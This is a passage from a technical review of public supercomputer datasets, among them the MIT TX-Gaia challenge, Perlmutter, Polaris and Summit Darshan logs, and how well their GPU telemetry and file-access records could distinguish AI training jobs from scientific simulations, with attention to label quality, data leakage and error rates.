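
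The forest made 2.6 times as many errors at the start of a run as in the middle. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which may look much the same for every network. Temperature may also cause early errors, because a GPU takes time to warm up or may still be hot from the previous job.

The mid-run score is a poor guide to monitoring jobs in progress, because a center can't locate a job's middle until the job ends. The scores of 90 to 91% on windows from random points are closer to what a center would get by checking a job at an arbitrary moment.

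### Several recordings of one job

Many labeled jobs used several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues treated each GPU's recording as a separate example with the same label. The start-of-run set contains 18,238 recordings from at most 3,430 jobs, an average of more than five per job. They don't mention keeping a job's recordings together when they split the data, so recordings from the same job could be in both the training and test sets.

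Weiss and colleagues, from the same group, name the tool they used for their own split. It keeps the mix of classes equal in both parts but doesn't group recordings by job. If each recording has an 80% chance of going into the training set, and a job used g GPUs, then for any of its recordings in the test set

chance that another recording of the same job is in training = 1 − 0.2^(g − 1)

This is 80% for a job with two GPUs and over 99% for one with four. GPUs that hold copies of the same model do the same work at the same time, so their recordings should be nearly identical. The classifier may therefore have been trained on near copies of many test examples, as in the study of single MPI calls at Berkeley Lab.

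This overlap probably raised the 93% figure, though only repeating the test would show by how much. Assigning whole jobs, rather than single recordings, to training or testing would remove the overlap, but the training data would still include other runs of the same network on the same cluster.

Weiss and colleagues later reached at least 95%, the only higher score the MIT group has reported. They divided each complete run into 100 or 1,000 windows and took the mean or standard deviation of each sensor in each window. They reached 90% when they used only a short stretch from the middle of the run, so the gain came from using the whole run, which is only available after the job ends. Their 19,481 recordings came from the same 3,430 jobs, so the overlap affects this score too.

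### No simulations among the labels

All 3,430 labeled jobs run neural networks, including the graph networks that work with molecules. The challenge therefore tests whether a classifier can distinguish networks such as U-Net and BERT from each other, but not from a fluid simulation. Because the test is closed-set, a classifier trained on these labels would label any simulation as one of the 26 networks. A 2026 paper on detecting AI training cites the challenge as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from simulation, but the challenge contains no simulations that a detector could mistake for AI training.

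The results could even be a bad sign for a general detector. If the sensors can tell 26 networks apart, then AI training produces a wide range of readings, and some simulations could fall within that range. But all 26 networks may still look more like each other than like any simulation.

Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications from the same cluster to the labeled jobs. Three years later, Prothmann and colleagues still described the labels as a resource for research on AI workloads and mentioned no simulation labels. They reported that MIT students in short courses developed new techniques for workload classification, but gave no accuracy figures.

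The MIT team could fill this gap with little work by running a dozen GPU simulation codes, including VASP and NAMD, on TX-Gaia and recording them with the same sensors. Researchers could then test a classifier on whole AI training and simulation programs held out from its training data. If the team still has the original job names, it could also use them to label its users' simulations.

Adding simulations from another machine would be riskier. The public Blue Waters data, which Samsi and colleagues call perhaps the most comprehensive available, cover 10.5 million jobs and include GPU temperature and power readings taken once a minute. But if all the AI jobs came from TX-Gaia and all the simulations from Blue Waters, a classifier could score perfectly just by telling the two machines apart.

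### Records from AI companies and laboratories

Philly is a Microsoft service for training neural networks. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 of its jobs from 75 days in late 2017. A monitoring system recorded processor, memory, network and GPU use once a minute. The labels show whether a job passed, failed or was stopped by its user. They also give a reason for failures, which the team extracted from the programs' logs with more than 230 rules.

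Helios is a SenseTime data center. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, released Slurm records of 3.36 million jobs on four of its clusters from April to September 2020. The records include each job's size, duration and outcome, but not the hardware measurements needed to fingerprint applications.

Acme is a newer trace from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on two of the laboratory's clusters, Seren and Kalos, which are used to develop large language models. The paper combines job records with DCGM readings taken every 15 seconds, and sorts jobs into types such as pretraining (the main, most expensive stage of training) and evaluation (testing a model). It leaves out the laboratory's clusters for AI in scientific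 research, where simulations would be more likely.

| Collection | Jobs | GPUs | Telemetry | Labels | AI present | Simulation present | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, labeled part | 3,430 | 448 in the cluster | GPU sensors every 100 ms, processors every 10 s | 26 neural networks | All jobs | No | Which network does a job run? |
| MIT, full collection | Over 2 million traces | 448 | The same | Outcome | Yes, unmarked | Probably, unmarked | How do users' jobs load the hardware? |
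| Philly | 96,260 | 2,490 | Server and GPU use every minute | Outcome, reason for failure | All jobs | No | Why does training fail or leave GPUs idle? |
| Helios | 3.36 million | 6,416 | None | Outcome | Nearly all jobs | None reported | How large and long are AI jobs? |
| Acme | 1.09 million | 4,704 | DCGM counters every 15 s | Job type, outcome | All jobs | No | How does pretraining differ from evaluation? |

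Other recent public data also concentrate on AI. Alibaba's PAI trace from 2020 mixes training with serving (running finished models for users). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a dataset of power profiles from January 2026 that, judging by the title, is also limited to generative AI.

### Size, duration and failure

More than half of the GPU jobs on each Helios cluster used a single GPU, but these jobs used only 3 to 12% of the GPU time. Jobs with eight or more GPUs used about 60% of the GPU time, though they were less than a tenth of all GPU jobs. The median GPU job lasted 206 seconds, because users ran many jobs only to test a model or find bugs. Hu and colleagues note that traditional supercomputing has the same imbalance between small and large jobs, so job size alone is a poor sign of AI training.

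The imbalance was even greater on Acme's Kalos cluster, where pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of the GPU time. Evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of the GPU time. A classifier that never recognized pretraining could still be right about 96.8% of jobs, but it would miss almost all the computing used for training. A center that wants to measure how much of its computing goes to training should therefore weight a detector's errors by GPU time.

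Many training jobs never finish. On Philly, 30.7% failed or were stopped by their users, and these used about 55% of the GPU time. On Helios, 37.6% of GPU jobs didn't complete, compared with 9.1% of CPU-only jobs. Among jobs with 64 or more GPUs, fewer than a quarter completed and users canceled roughly 70%. Hu and colleagues explain that people often stop training once a model is good enough or is clearly doing badly.

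Frequent cancellation might therefore suggest AI training, but people also cancel simulations that go wrong, and neither dataset includes simulations for comparison. Other jobs fail too soon to produce useful telemetry. On Philly, half of the failures from syntax errors happened within about 35 seconds, too soon to fill a one-minute window.

Philly also shows how much GPU utilization can vary for a single network. Jeon and colleagues trained ResNet-50, one of the 26 networks in the MIT challenge, on two GPUs under different conditions. Utilization was 57.7% with both GPUs in one server and 49.6% with them split across two. It fell to about 37% when other jobs competed for the same connections. On a single server, doubling the number of images per batch raised utilization to 71.1%.

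A classifier that relied on utilization might therefore mistake a change in conditions for a change of network. This is a concern for the MIT data because variation in GPU utilization was among the three most useful features in one of Tang and colleagues' baselines.

Training has also changed over time. Median GPU utilization was 48% on Philly in 2017, but 97% and 99% on Acme's two clusters in 2023. The language models trained on Acme had 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. The MIT labels cover only much smaller models, such as BERT, so a detector built on them would need new examples before a center could trust it on current training jobs.

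## Perlmutter: machine learning and simulation jobs under the same GPU counters

Perlmutter runs simulations and machine-learning jobs on the same GPUs, and LDMS records both with the same DCGM counters. Its records therefore include simulations, which the labeled MIT data lack. Cankur, Austin and Bhatele (2025) compared the two kinds of job in *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter*. They didn't build a classifier and left application fingerprinting for future work, but their measurements give a rough idea of how well a simple rule could tell the two kinds apart.

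### The jobs and the counters

The study covers 345,154 jobs that ran between 16 August and 13 December 2023. Every ten seconds, eight counters recorded each GPU's utilization, memory transfers, memory in use, the share of its multiprocessors at work, and the activity of its tensor cores and its ordinary 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic units.

Cankur and colleagues removed jobs run by staff, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs that didn't complete. The last filter may have removed more training than simulation, since users often stop training early, as they did on Helios. Others let a training job run until it hits its time limit and then restart it from a checkpoint. Slurm doesn't count a job that times out as completed. Sheinberg and colleagues mention such restarts as one reason 34% of the jobs on Princeton's cluster timed out.

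### Labels from eighteen keywords

Cankur and colleagues labeled a job as machine learning if its submit line, the command that sends it to the scheduler, contained any of 18 words:

- activities: epoch, training, inference, classification, detection, activation
- types of model: neural, deep, cnn, rnn, lstm, transformer, bert, autoencoder
- software: tensorflow, pytorch, keras, sklearn

This rule is easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of jobs, but it misses many machine learning jobs. The command "sbatch train.sh" contains none of the 18 words, because the list has "training" but not "train". The list also omits "gpt", "llm" and "torchrun", PyTorch's launch command.

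The rule can also label a simulation as machine learning. EPOCH is a plasma simulation code, and "activation" can refer to what neutrons do to a reactor wall. If the rule matches parts of words, a folder name containing "Robert" or "Hilbert" could also trigger the label, because both contain "bert".

Even a correctly labeled job may not have trained a neural network. "Inference" usually means running a trained model, and sklearn is a library used mostly for simpler statistical methods.

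In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur calls the rule a "coarse heuristic" that may miss some machine-learning jobs and wrongly include other jobs, but considers it good enough for a broad comparison. The team's later study of 75,703 jobs from March 2025 omits the comparison.

These labels are the weak point for anyone training a classifier. The thesis reports that 2.62% of jobs were machine learning, and its chart of the two groups shows 253 machine-learning jobs and 9,399 others. If just 1% of the others were really machine learning, the rule would have missed 94 such jobs, more than a third of the number it found. A classifier would learn to treat those 94 as simulations. If it labeled one of them as machine learning anyway, the test would count that correct answer as a false alarm.

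A classifier given the job's name could also reproduce the keyword rule without using any telemetry. When Oztop and colleagues predicted the power and memory use of Perlmutter jobs before the jobs ran, the job name, user name and time limit were generally the most useful inputs. A fair test of telemetry would have to leave such fields out.

### Very busy or nearly idle

The groups differ most clearly in mean GPU utilization. The table adds up the counts printed on the charts in Cankur's thesis. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran.

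| Mean GPU utilization | Machine-learning jobs | Other jobs | Machine-learning GPU-hours | Other GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9% | 76 (30%) | 442 (5%) | 4,358 | 33,372 |
| 10–29% | 41 (16%) | 1,792 (19%) | 2,355 | 43,439 |
| 30–69% | 32 (13%) | 6,744 (72%) | 1,103 | 92,210 |
| 70–100% | 104 (41%) | 421 (4%) | 22,165 | 15,433 |
| Total | 253 | 9,399 | 29,981 | 184,454 |

Most machine-learning jobs kept their GPUs either very busy or nearly idle, while most other jobs fell in between. Cankur and colleagues suggest that the nearly idle jobs were small experiments and the busy ones were serious training runs. That is plausible, but they didn't check individual jobs.

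If a center flagged every job with a mean utilization of 70% or more, it would find 104 of the 253 machine-learning jobs (41% recall) and wrongly flag 421 of the 9,399 others (a 4.5% false-positive rate). Only 20% of the flagged jobs would be machine learning (20% precision). Also flagging jobs with a mean utilization below 10% would raise recall to 71% but lower precision to 17%.

The rule does much better when weighted by GPU time. Jobs at 70% utilization or above used 74% of all machine-learning GPU-hours, and 59% of the GPU-hours flagged would belong to machine learning. So even a crude threshold might help estimate how much computing goes to machine learning, though it couldn't establish that a particular user is running it. But these figures depend on a few large jobs. Twenty-nine machine-learning jobs with utilization between 70% and 79% used a third of the machine-learning GPU-hours.

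These scores are also optimistic because the threshold comes from the same data it is tested on. The charts cover only 9,652 jobs, less than 3% of the dataset, and those jobs don't look like a random sample. Mean utilization was below 30% for 24% of them, but for at least 43% of jobs in the full dataset. Neither the preprint nor the thesis explains the smaller number of jobs where it presents the charts.

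### Changes over time and between GPUs

Cankur and colleagues also measured how steadily a job used its GPUs. For each GPU,

temporal imbalance = 1 − average utilization ÷ peak utilization

A GPU that peaks at 100% scores 0.2 if it averages 80% and 0.9 if it averages 10%. Each job gets the score of its least steady GPU. Machine-learning jobs most often scored around 0.2 and the other jobs around 0.9, so the machine-learning jobs tended to be steadier.

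This difference is hard to reconcile with the table above. A GPU can score 0.9 only if its average utilization is 10% or less, yet more than half of the other jobs in the table averaged between 40% and 59%. Perhaps many of them left one GPU almost unused, or the two charts cover different sets of jobs.

A second measure shows how evenly a job uses its GPUs. For each minute of the job,

spatial imbalance = 1 − average across GPUs ÷ busiest GPU

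and the job's score is the average over all its minutes. Most of the other jobs scored around 0.5, while machine-learning scores were spread more evenly and reached about 0.9.

High scores on this measure often reflect how Perlmutter allocates its nodes rather than what a program computes. A user who needs one GPU often gets a whole node with four, and a job that uses only one of the four scores 0.75 whether it trains a network or simulates a molecule. In the March 2025 data, Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of four-GPU jobs left three of their GPUs idle throughout.

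For both measures, the preprint shows the shapes of the distributions but doesn't give the number of jobs where the groups overlap, so error rates like those for utilization can't be calculated.

The third measure, burstiness, starts from sudden jumps, where utilization rises by more than 15 percentage points between two readings. It then looks at the gaps between jumps:

burstiness = (standard deviation of gaps − mean gap) ÷ (standard deviation of gaps + mean gap)

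Perfectly regular jumps give a burstiness score of −1, and very irregular ones approach 1. The preprint compares burstiness only between jobs with high utilization and the rest, not between machine learning and other jobs. Scores were above 0 for 39% of the high-utilization jobs and below 0 for more than 80% of the rest. Since machine-learning jobs are common at both ends of the utilization range, these figures don't show how bursty those jobs are.

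Burstiness may not separate the groups well. A training job that pauses every half hour to save a checkpoint and a simulation that pauses as often to write its results both have regular jumps.

All three measures, like the comparison in the table, use the simple utilization counter, which shows only whether any code is running on the GPU. The counters for memory and for the different arithmetic circuits should be more informative, but the preprint gives no separate machine-learning figures for them. It says only that machine-learning jobs often rely on 32-bit arithmetic or mix in tensor operations.

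### Tensor cores, number formats and memory

The later study shows which circuits were active in each of the 75,703 jobs but does not separate machine learning jobs from the rest. The main combinations of active circuits are below.

| Active circuits | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Median temporal imbalance | Median spatial imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit only | 33,675 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
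| 64-bit and tensor | 13,721 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 32-bit only | 4,485 | 6% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 32-bit and tensor | 2,694 | 4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A detector that treated tensor activity as a sign of AI would probably be wrong about most of the jobs it flagged. Of the 21,165 jobs that used tensor cores, 65% also used the 64-bit circuits, which simulations often need and neural networks rarely need.

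Tensor activity without 64-bit activity is a better clue, and it narrows the search to 7,157 jobs, or 9.5% of the total. The jobs that combined 32-bit and tensor activity were also the steadiest, with a median temporal imbalance close to the 0.2 that was typical of machine learning in 2023. This is encouraging, but nobody has checked how many of these jobs trained a neural network. The rule would miss training that uses only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Cankur and colleagues warn that some "tensor only" jobs may have had too little other activity to pass their threshold.

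Only 178 jobs used the ordinary 16-bit circuits. This doesn't mean that 16-bit training was rare, because it mostly runs on tensor cores.

The same study classifies jobs as compute-bound (limited by arithmetic) or memory-bound (limited by how fast data reach the processor), and finds that 81% are memory-bound. These labels would be misleading in a search for AI training because they depend on the number of 64-bit operations per byte moved. For a training job that does no 64-bit arithmetic, that number is zero, so the job would count as memory-bound even if it multiplied large matrices continuously.

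Memory use might help distinguish AI training from simulation. In three quarters of the VASP jobs that Oztop and colleagues studied, the materials code never used more than about 22% of the GPU's memory, while TensorFlow reserves nearly all of it by default. A classifier could use this difference, but it would be detecting one package's default setting, which users can turn off. Of the 2,947 Perlmutter jobs whose users requested the larger 80-gigabyte GPUs, 17% used at least 90% of the GPU memory at their peak, but the study doesn't identify those jobs.

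### What one chemistry code does to an average

VASP accounted for at least 20.2% of the jobs on Perlmutter's GPU nodes in March 2025, more than any other application. If a detector wrongly flagged every VASP job as training, and no other simulation, its false-positive rate would be about 20%. This is a concern because VASP relies on the same kind of matrix algebra that dominates training.

The opposite problem is easier to overlook. Besides 32,322 VASP jobs, Oztop and colleagues had GPU records for four other applications:

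| Application | Field | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| VASP | Materials | 32,322 |
| Atlas | Particle physics | 655 |
| Quantum Espresso | Materials | 363 |
| E3SM | Climate | 267 |
| LAMMPS | Molecular simulation | 134 |

They used these records to predict power and memory use, not to detect AI. Suppose someone tested a detector of AI training on them, and it cleared every VASP job but flagged every job from the other four applications. Its false-positive rate would be only 4.2%, because VASP makes up 95.8% of the jobs. Averaged over applications instead of jobs, the rate would be 80%.

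A single average is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would classify a program that wasn't in its training data. A separate error rate for each application would be more useful, as would a test with VASP left out of the training data.

VASP's weight also depends on whether we count jobs or node-hours. The 32,322 jobs used about 5,480 node-hours, an average of roughly ten minutes on one node. That is around 0.4% of the 1.3 million or so node-hours that Perlmutter's GPU nodes can provide in a month. The team didn't have GPU records for all VASP jobs, so the code's full share was higher. Still, short runs can dominate an error rate based on the number of jobs while hardly affecting how much of the machine goes to simulation.

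### Polaris and Princeton

A detector developed on Perlmutter would also need testing on another machine. Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory, is a natural candidate because its 560 nodes also have four A100 GPUs each. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Polaris's GPU readings, taken every five seconds, for the whole of 2024.

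They aimed to save energy, and besides power they used only utilization, memory activity and memory allocation, not the tensor or precision counters. The job records they describe contain the user, project, size, times and queue, but no label for AI or simulation. Their job classes start at ten nodes, whereas 85% of the Perlmutter jobs in March 2025 used a single node.

Even measures with the same name differ between the two machines. Cornelius and colleagues calculate spatial imbalance from the highest utilization each node reaches during the job. If two nodes take turns working at full speed, a minute at a time, both reach 100% and the job scores 0. The Perlmutter formula gives 0.5 for two GPUs that take turns in the same way. A classifier trained on one version would not work correctly on the other, so its builders would have to recompute the measure from the raw readings.

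The Princeton cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored also has A100 GPUs, and its readings are frequent enough that they could reveal the timing of individual training steps. But 95% of its 7,399 jobs requested a single GPU, so only about 370 could show how GPUs exchange gradients.

The Princeton data classify jobs only by the user's department, which is no substitute for a label. Half of the single-GPU jobs kept less than 5% of the GPU's multiprocessors busy on average, and such low activity may make a job hard to classify from its GPU counters.

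## Storage records: how deep learning and simulation read and write files

Many simulations look like AI training in GPU counters, but storage records may help tell them apart because the two kinds of job use files differently. Training needs to read a dataset, while a simulation mostly writes results. Large supercomputers already record file access with Darshan, the tool mentioned earlier.

### What Darshan records

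Darshan puts code between a program and the functions it calls to open, read and write files. *Tools for Analyzing Parallel I/O* (2018) describes two ways of doing this. If a program loads its libraries when it starts, Darshan loads as well and intercepts the calls. If all the libraries are built into the program, Darshan's code must be added when the user builds the program.

While the program runs, Darshan only updates totals in a limited amount of memory. When the program ends, Darshan compresses the totals and writes them to a log. For the whole run, the log gives the job number, user, program name, number of processes, and start and end times. For each file, it gives:

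- the file's name
- the bytes read and written
- the number of calls in each size range
- the time spent on them
- how often one access continued where the previous one stopped

Darshan keeps separate totals for three sets of file functions: POSIX (the basic Linux calls), STDIO (the C language's buffered calls, often used for text) and MPI-IO (for many processes sharing a file). These totals can show very different patterns for the same job. *Expanding Community Access to Real-World HPC Application I/O Characterization Data Using Darshan* (Snyder, Carns and colleagues, 2025) describes a 512-process job that wrote about 860 GB to 122 shared files. All the processes wrote equal amounts in the MPI-IO totals, but one process did nearly all the writing in the POSIX totals because the MPI library had passed the other processes' data to it.

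Darshan's standard log doesn't list individual accesses in order. An extension called DXT does, but centers don't usually enable it by default because it slows programs down more than the standard log does, according to *IOAgent* (2026). Newer versions of Darshan also record roughly how much each process read and wrote over time. That would be enough to show an hourly checkpoint, but not the order in which a program read its training examples.

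### What Darshan misses

Darshan is on by default on Argonne's Polaris and in production use on Aurora, Perlmutter and Frontier, but it doesn't record every job. Snyder and colleagues compared 611,606 Polaris logs from May 2024 to February 2025 with the scheduler's records and found that jobs with a log accounted for only about 20% of node-hours. Even that figure overstates coverage, because they counted a whole job as covered if any program in it left a log.

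They give several reasons for the gaps:

- Programs that don't use MPI leave no log unless the user asks for one. This includes many Python frameworks for AI.
- An MPI program leaves no log if it crashes or otherwise stops before closing MPI.
- Users can turn Darshan off or send their logs to a private directory.
- Darshan doesn't cover work outside scheduled jobs, such as copying a dataset onto the machine.

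The first two gaps are especially bad for finding AI training, which mostly uses NCCL instead of MPI and often runs until its time limit. Darshan has features that could cover both cases, but Polaris doesn't use them.

Log coverage also varied, from under 5% of node-hours in July 2024 to over 40% in February 2025. In July, one project used more than 40% of the node-hours and left almost no logs. A center couldn't treat a missing log as a sign of AI training, because most of the machine's work has no log, whatever the application.

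Many logs contain little information for classifying a job. About a third of the Polaris logs recorded no file access through any of the three sets of functions. Half of the runs that used POSIX moved 3 MB or less.

### The textbook contrast

*I/O in Machine Learning Applications on HPC Systems* (2024) summarizes the usual view that traditional supercomputer jobs mostly write data in bursts, while machine learning jobs mostly read data, often from many small files.

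Training an image classifier fits this description well. Suppose a dataset has 1.3 million photographs, each in its own 100 kB file, for a total of 130 GB. Training goes through the whole dataset many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The program shuffles the photographs before each epoch. Over 90 epochs, it opens files 117 million times and reads 11.7 TB. If it saves a 100 MB model after each epoch, it writes only 9 GB.

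The 64-process simulation from the earlier example, with ten variables in blocks of 512³ cells, holds about 690 GB of data. It might read that much once, to load its starting state. If it then saves its full state every hour for a day, it writes about 16.5 TB in 24 large bursts, with almost no file access in between.

Whether a center can observe the rereading depends on where it measures. A node can keep recently used files in memory, and each Polaris node has 512 GB, enough for the whole photograph collection. A monitor on the storage servers might therefore record reads from only the first of the 90 epochs. Darshan counts every read the program makes, including those served from memory.

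Programs other than AI training can also reread files many times. The most extreme job that Snyder and colleagues found on Polaris had eight processes, each of which wrote a file of about 1 GB at the start and then read it back more than 60,000 times in eight hours. They don't identify the program, but some quantum chemistry programs work this way, storing intermediate results on disk and rereading them at every iteration. The same user's 355 runs accounted for 97% of all data moved through STDIO on Polaris, so a rule based on the volume of rereading would mostly reflect one person's jobs.

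### Machine learning on Summit

*Characterizing Machine Learning I/O Workloads on Leadership Scale HPC Systems* (Paul, Karimi and Wang, 2021) is the largest study of machine learning's file access on a supercomputer. It covers Summit, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine with 4,608 nodes and six GPUs per node. Of the 845,036 jobs that ran on Summit in 2020, only 279,642 had Darshan logs, and the team labeled 23,389 of these as machine learning.

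The team labeled jobs by searching for 42 keywords in program names and in the names of the files each job opened. File names can reveal training even when the program's name is uninformative, as when a job opens "imagenet" or a file ending in ".tfrecord", TensorFlow's data format. But some of the keywords, such as "epoch", "prediction", "regression" and "interpolate", can also match jobs that aren't deep learning. Weather codes make predictions, programmers run regression tests to check that new code hasn't broken old features, and many simulations interpolate between grid points.

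In a follow-up study, *I/O performance analysis of machine learning workloads on leadership scale supercomputer*, Karimi, Paul and Wang (2022) claim that this keyword method produces no false positives, but they don't report checking a sample of jobs. They acknowledge that they can't tell how many machine-learning jobs the keywords missed. The labeled jobs were 2.8% of all jobs that ran on Summit, not close to 9% as the study reports, and about 8% of the jobs with logs.

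Many of the labeled jobs probably didn't train neural networks. Several keywords refer to random forests, which usually run on CPUs. Karimi and colleagues matched 15,165 of the jobs to power readings and classified 55% of those as using only CPUs, because their GPUs drew little power.

Paul and colleagues sorted jobs by the balance between reading and writing:

balance = (bytes read − bytes written) ÷ (bytes read + bytes written)

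A job counted as read-intensive at 0.5 or above, meaning it read at least three times as much as it wrote, as write-intensive at −0.5 or below, and as mixed in between. The table gives the results for four fields. The percentages cover jobs that used only Summit's shared file system, and the last two columns are averages over all labeled jobs in the field.

| Field | Read-intensive | Write-intensive | Mixed | Reads under 1 MB per job | Writes under 1 MB per job |
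|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 82% | 9% | 8% | 5.1 million | 2.0 million |
| Chemistry | 77% | 10% | 14% | 0.9 million | 17.7 million |
| Biology | 43% | 25% | 32% | 29.2 million | 54.1 million |
| Materials | 21% | 19% | 60% | 5.3 million | 4.5 million |

The textbook description fits computer science fairly well, but not materials science, where only a fifth of the jobs were read-intensive. Projects that listed machine learning as their field fit it best, averaging 390,000 small reads per job and only about 1,600 small writes.

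A rule that flagged read-intensive jobs would miss many of the jobs labeled as machine learning. By Karimi and colleagues' counts, 59% of the labeled jobs with power readings were read-intensive, 25% were write-intensive and 15% were mixed. Among the jobs they classified as using only GPUs, which are more likely to be training neural networks, 74% were read-intensive. The rule's false-positive rate is unknown because the team analyzed only the labeled jobs. The other 256,253 jobs with logs could have served as a comparison group, though some would have been machine-learning jobs that lacked an identifying keyword.

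Paul and colleagues also found that almost 99% of read and write calls were smaller than 10 MB. They took this to mean that machine learning reads and writes many small files, but a program can also read one huge file in small pieces. Call counts are also a poor measure of data volume. In computer science jobs, 91% of reads were under 1 MB, yet the larger reads moved at least 1.1 TB per job on average.

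Some Summit users copied their data to a burst buffer, a fast drive inside each node, before reading it repeatedly. Only 1,046 of the 23,389 jobs used these drives. Wider use would hide rereading from monitors on the shared file system, as caching in memory does.

### Language models write like simulations

Training a large language model reads files differently from image training. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters trains for 60 days on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program stores each token as a 4-byte number and reads it once. The dataset is then 60 TB, so the job reads about 12 MB per second on average, or about 11 kB per second for each of 1,024 GPUs. A log would not show repeated passes over the data. It also wouldn't show millions of small files, because developers usually pack the tokens into large ones.

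The checkpoints, however, are very large, because the program needs more than the weights to resume training properly. For each parameter, a typical setup stores a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte precise copy, and two 4-byte running averages of past gradients, for a total of 14 bytes. For 70 billion parameters, that is 980 GB, not much more than the 690 GB that the example simulation saves.

The next table applies the Summit team's formula to these examples. The results depend heavily on how often the training job saves a checkpoint, which its user decides.

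| Example job | Data read | Data written | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image training, 90 epochs | 11.7 TB | 0.009 TB | 1.00 |
| Simulation, state saved every hour for a day | 0.69 TB | 16.5 TB | −0.92 |
| Language model, checkpoint every hour | 60 TB | 1,411 TB | −0.92 |
| Language model, checkpoint every 6 hours | 60 TB | 235 TB | −0.59 |
| Language model, checkpoint every day | 60 TB | 59 TB | 0.01 |

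The language model job has the same balance of reads and writes as the simulation if it saves checkpoints hourly, and counts as mixed if it saves them daily. It is not read-intensive in either case. A detector that had learned the textbook pattern, in which deep learning mostly reads files, would therefore find the small image job but miss the far larger language model job.

The remaining difference is that the language model keeps reading new data between checkpoints, while the simulation reads almost nothing after it starts. But 12 MB per second is a faint signal on a file system that can deliver hundreds of gigabytes per second, and some simulations also read during the run. A regional weather model, for example, regularly reads new data about conditions at its borders.

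### Grouping jobs at NERSC and in Hamburg

Clustering groups jobs with similar measurements, so it might separate training from simulation without anyone labeling the jobs first. Two teams clustered jobs by their file records, though neither was looking for AI. One used logs from NERSC's Cori, and the other used data from the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) in Hamburg.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *HPC Workload Characterization Using Feature Selection and Clustering*, used four months of Darshan logs from Cori, from October 2017 to January 2018. They kept runs that moved more than 1 GB, which left 62,946 runs of 353 applications. Their best results came from k-means, a method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They tried between 3 and 20 groups, and 3 gave the clearest separation:

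- jobs with a few hundred processes, mostly small reads and writes, and slow file access
- jobs with about 1,000 processes and larger reads and writes
- jobs with more than 70,000 processes on average, which opened many files and had the fastest file access

These groups mainly reflect the size of a job and how efficiently it uses storage, partly because the team chose features for their relationship to file-access speed. With 353 applications in three groups, each group must contain many different programs, but the team doesn't report which programs are in which group. Increasing the number of groups to 15 didn't help much, because most jobs stayed in one large group and nine of the groups had no distinct character.

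At DKRZ, Betke and Kunkel (2019) used counters from the file system's software on each node instead of Darshan, so they also covered programs without MPI. In *Footprinting Parallel I/O*, they started with 70,846 jobs that ran on the supercomputer Mistral over several days in December 2018. They kept the 33,193 that had completed on its two main sets of compute nodes, and analyzed them as follows:

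1. They recorded 13 measures of file access every five seconds and cut each job into ten-minute segments.
2. They summarized each segment in 1,872 statistics.
3. They used k-means to sort the segments into eight classes.
4. For each job, they calculated the share of its segments in each class. This list of eight shares is the job's footprint.
5. They used k-means again to sort the footprints into eight groups of jobs.

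One of the eight classes contained 91% of all segments, including those with no file access and those with ordinary amounts. Betke and Kunkel could describe only two of the classes in words. The method did find jobs that use storage heavily. By their own scoring, there were 487 such jobs, and 395 of them were in a single group of 404.

That is useful for protecting a center's file system, but it doesn't identify what a job computes. Betke and Kunkel also left out jobs on Mistral's GPU nodes, where neural-network training would most likely have run.

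In *Classifying Temporal Characteristics of Job I/O Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2021), Betke and Kunkel compared how file access changed over time in one million jobs. General-purpose clustering gave poor results, so they developed their own algorithm. They warn that the same simulation can show different file access when rerun, because other jobs compete for the same storage.

Their method could easily miss a language model's reading, because it labels a ten-minute segment as low activity if its reading is below the 99th percentile for that measure. If the 1,024 GPUs in the example are spread over 128 nodes, each node reads about 90 kB per second, which would probably count as low. Only the checkpoints might stand out, and they look like a simulation's checkpoints.

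### No classifier from file records alone

No published classifier appears to separate AI training from simulation by file access alone. Paul and colleagues planned to build a tool to recognize machine-learning jobs in Darshan logs without keywords, but their later work on Summit still used keywords. Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues (2019) used the share of time spent on file access as only one of several features in their work on Mira. None of the German centers in *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* used machine learning to classify jobs in everyday operation.

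Data exist for a first test, but good labels are scarce. Karimi and colleagues have published a month of Summit's Darshan logs. Snyder and colleagues add new Polaris logs to a public collection every day, but they replace user names, command lines and file names with codes, so outsiders can't label the jobs by keyword. Snyder and colleagues hope to add information about projects and applications.

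Researchers could also generate labeled examples with DLIO, a benchmark by Devarajan and colleagues that imitates how deep learning programs access files. DLIO creates an artificial dataset, reads it in batches as a training program would, and pauses for a set time in place of the computation. Researchers could produce many training-like patterns with little compute by changing the file sizes, batch sizes and checkpoint intervals. A classifier could do well on these patterns just by learning DLIO's settings, so researchers would still need to test it on real training jobs, including language models, and on real simulations that read a lot of data.

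DLIO also shows that file records can mislead, since it produces the file access of training without training anything. A user can also easily make a real training job's file records look less like textbook training by packing a million photographs into a few large files, copying them to a local drive, or saving checkpoints more often. These changes wouldn't affect the model the job produces. Some of them even make training faster, so many users already make them with no intention of hiding anything.

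## A 2026 detector of AI training built on standard GPU counters

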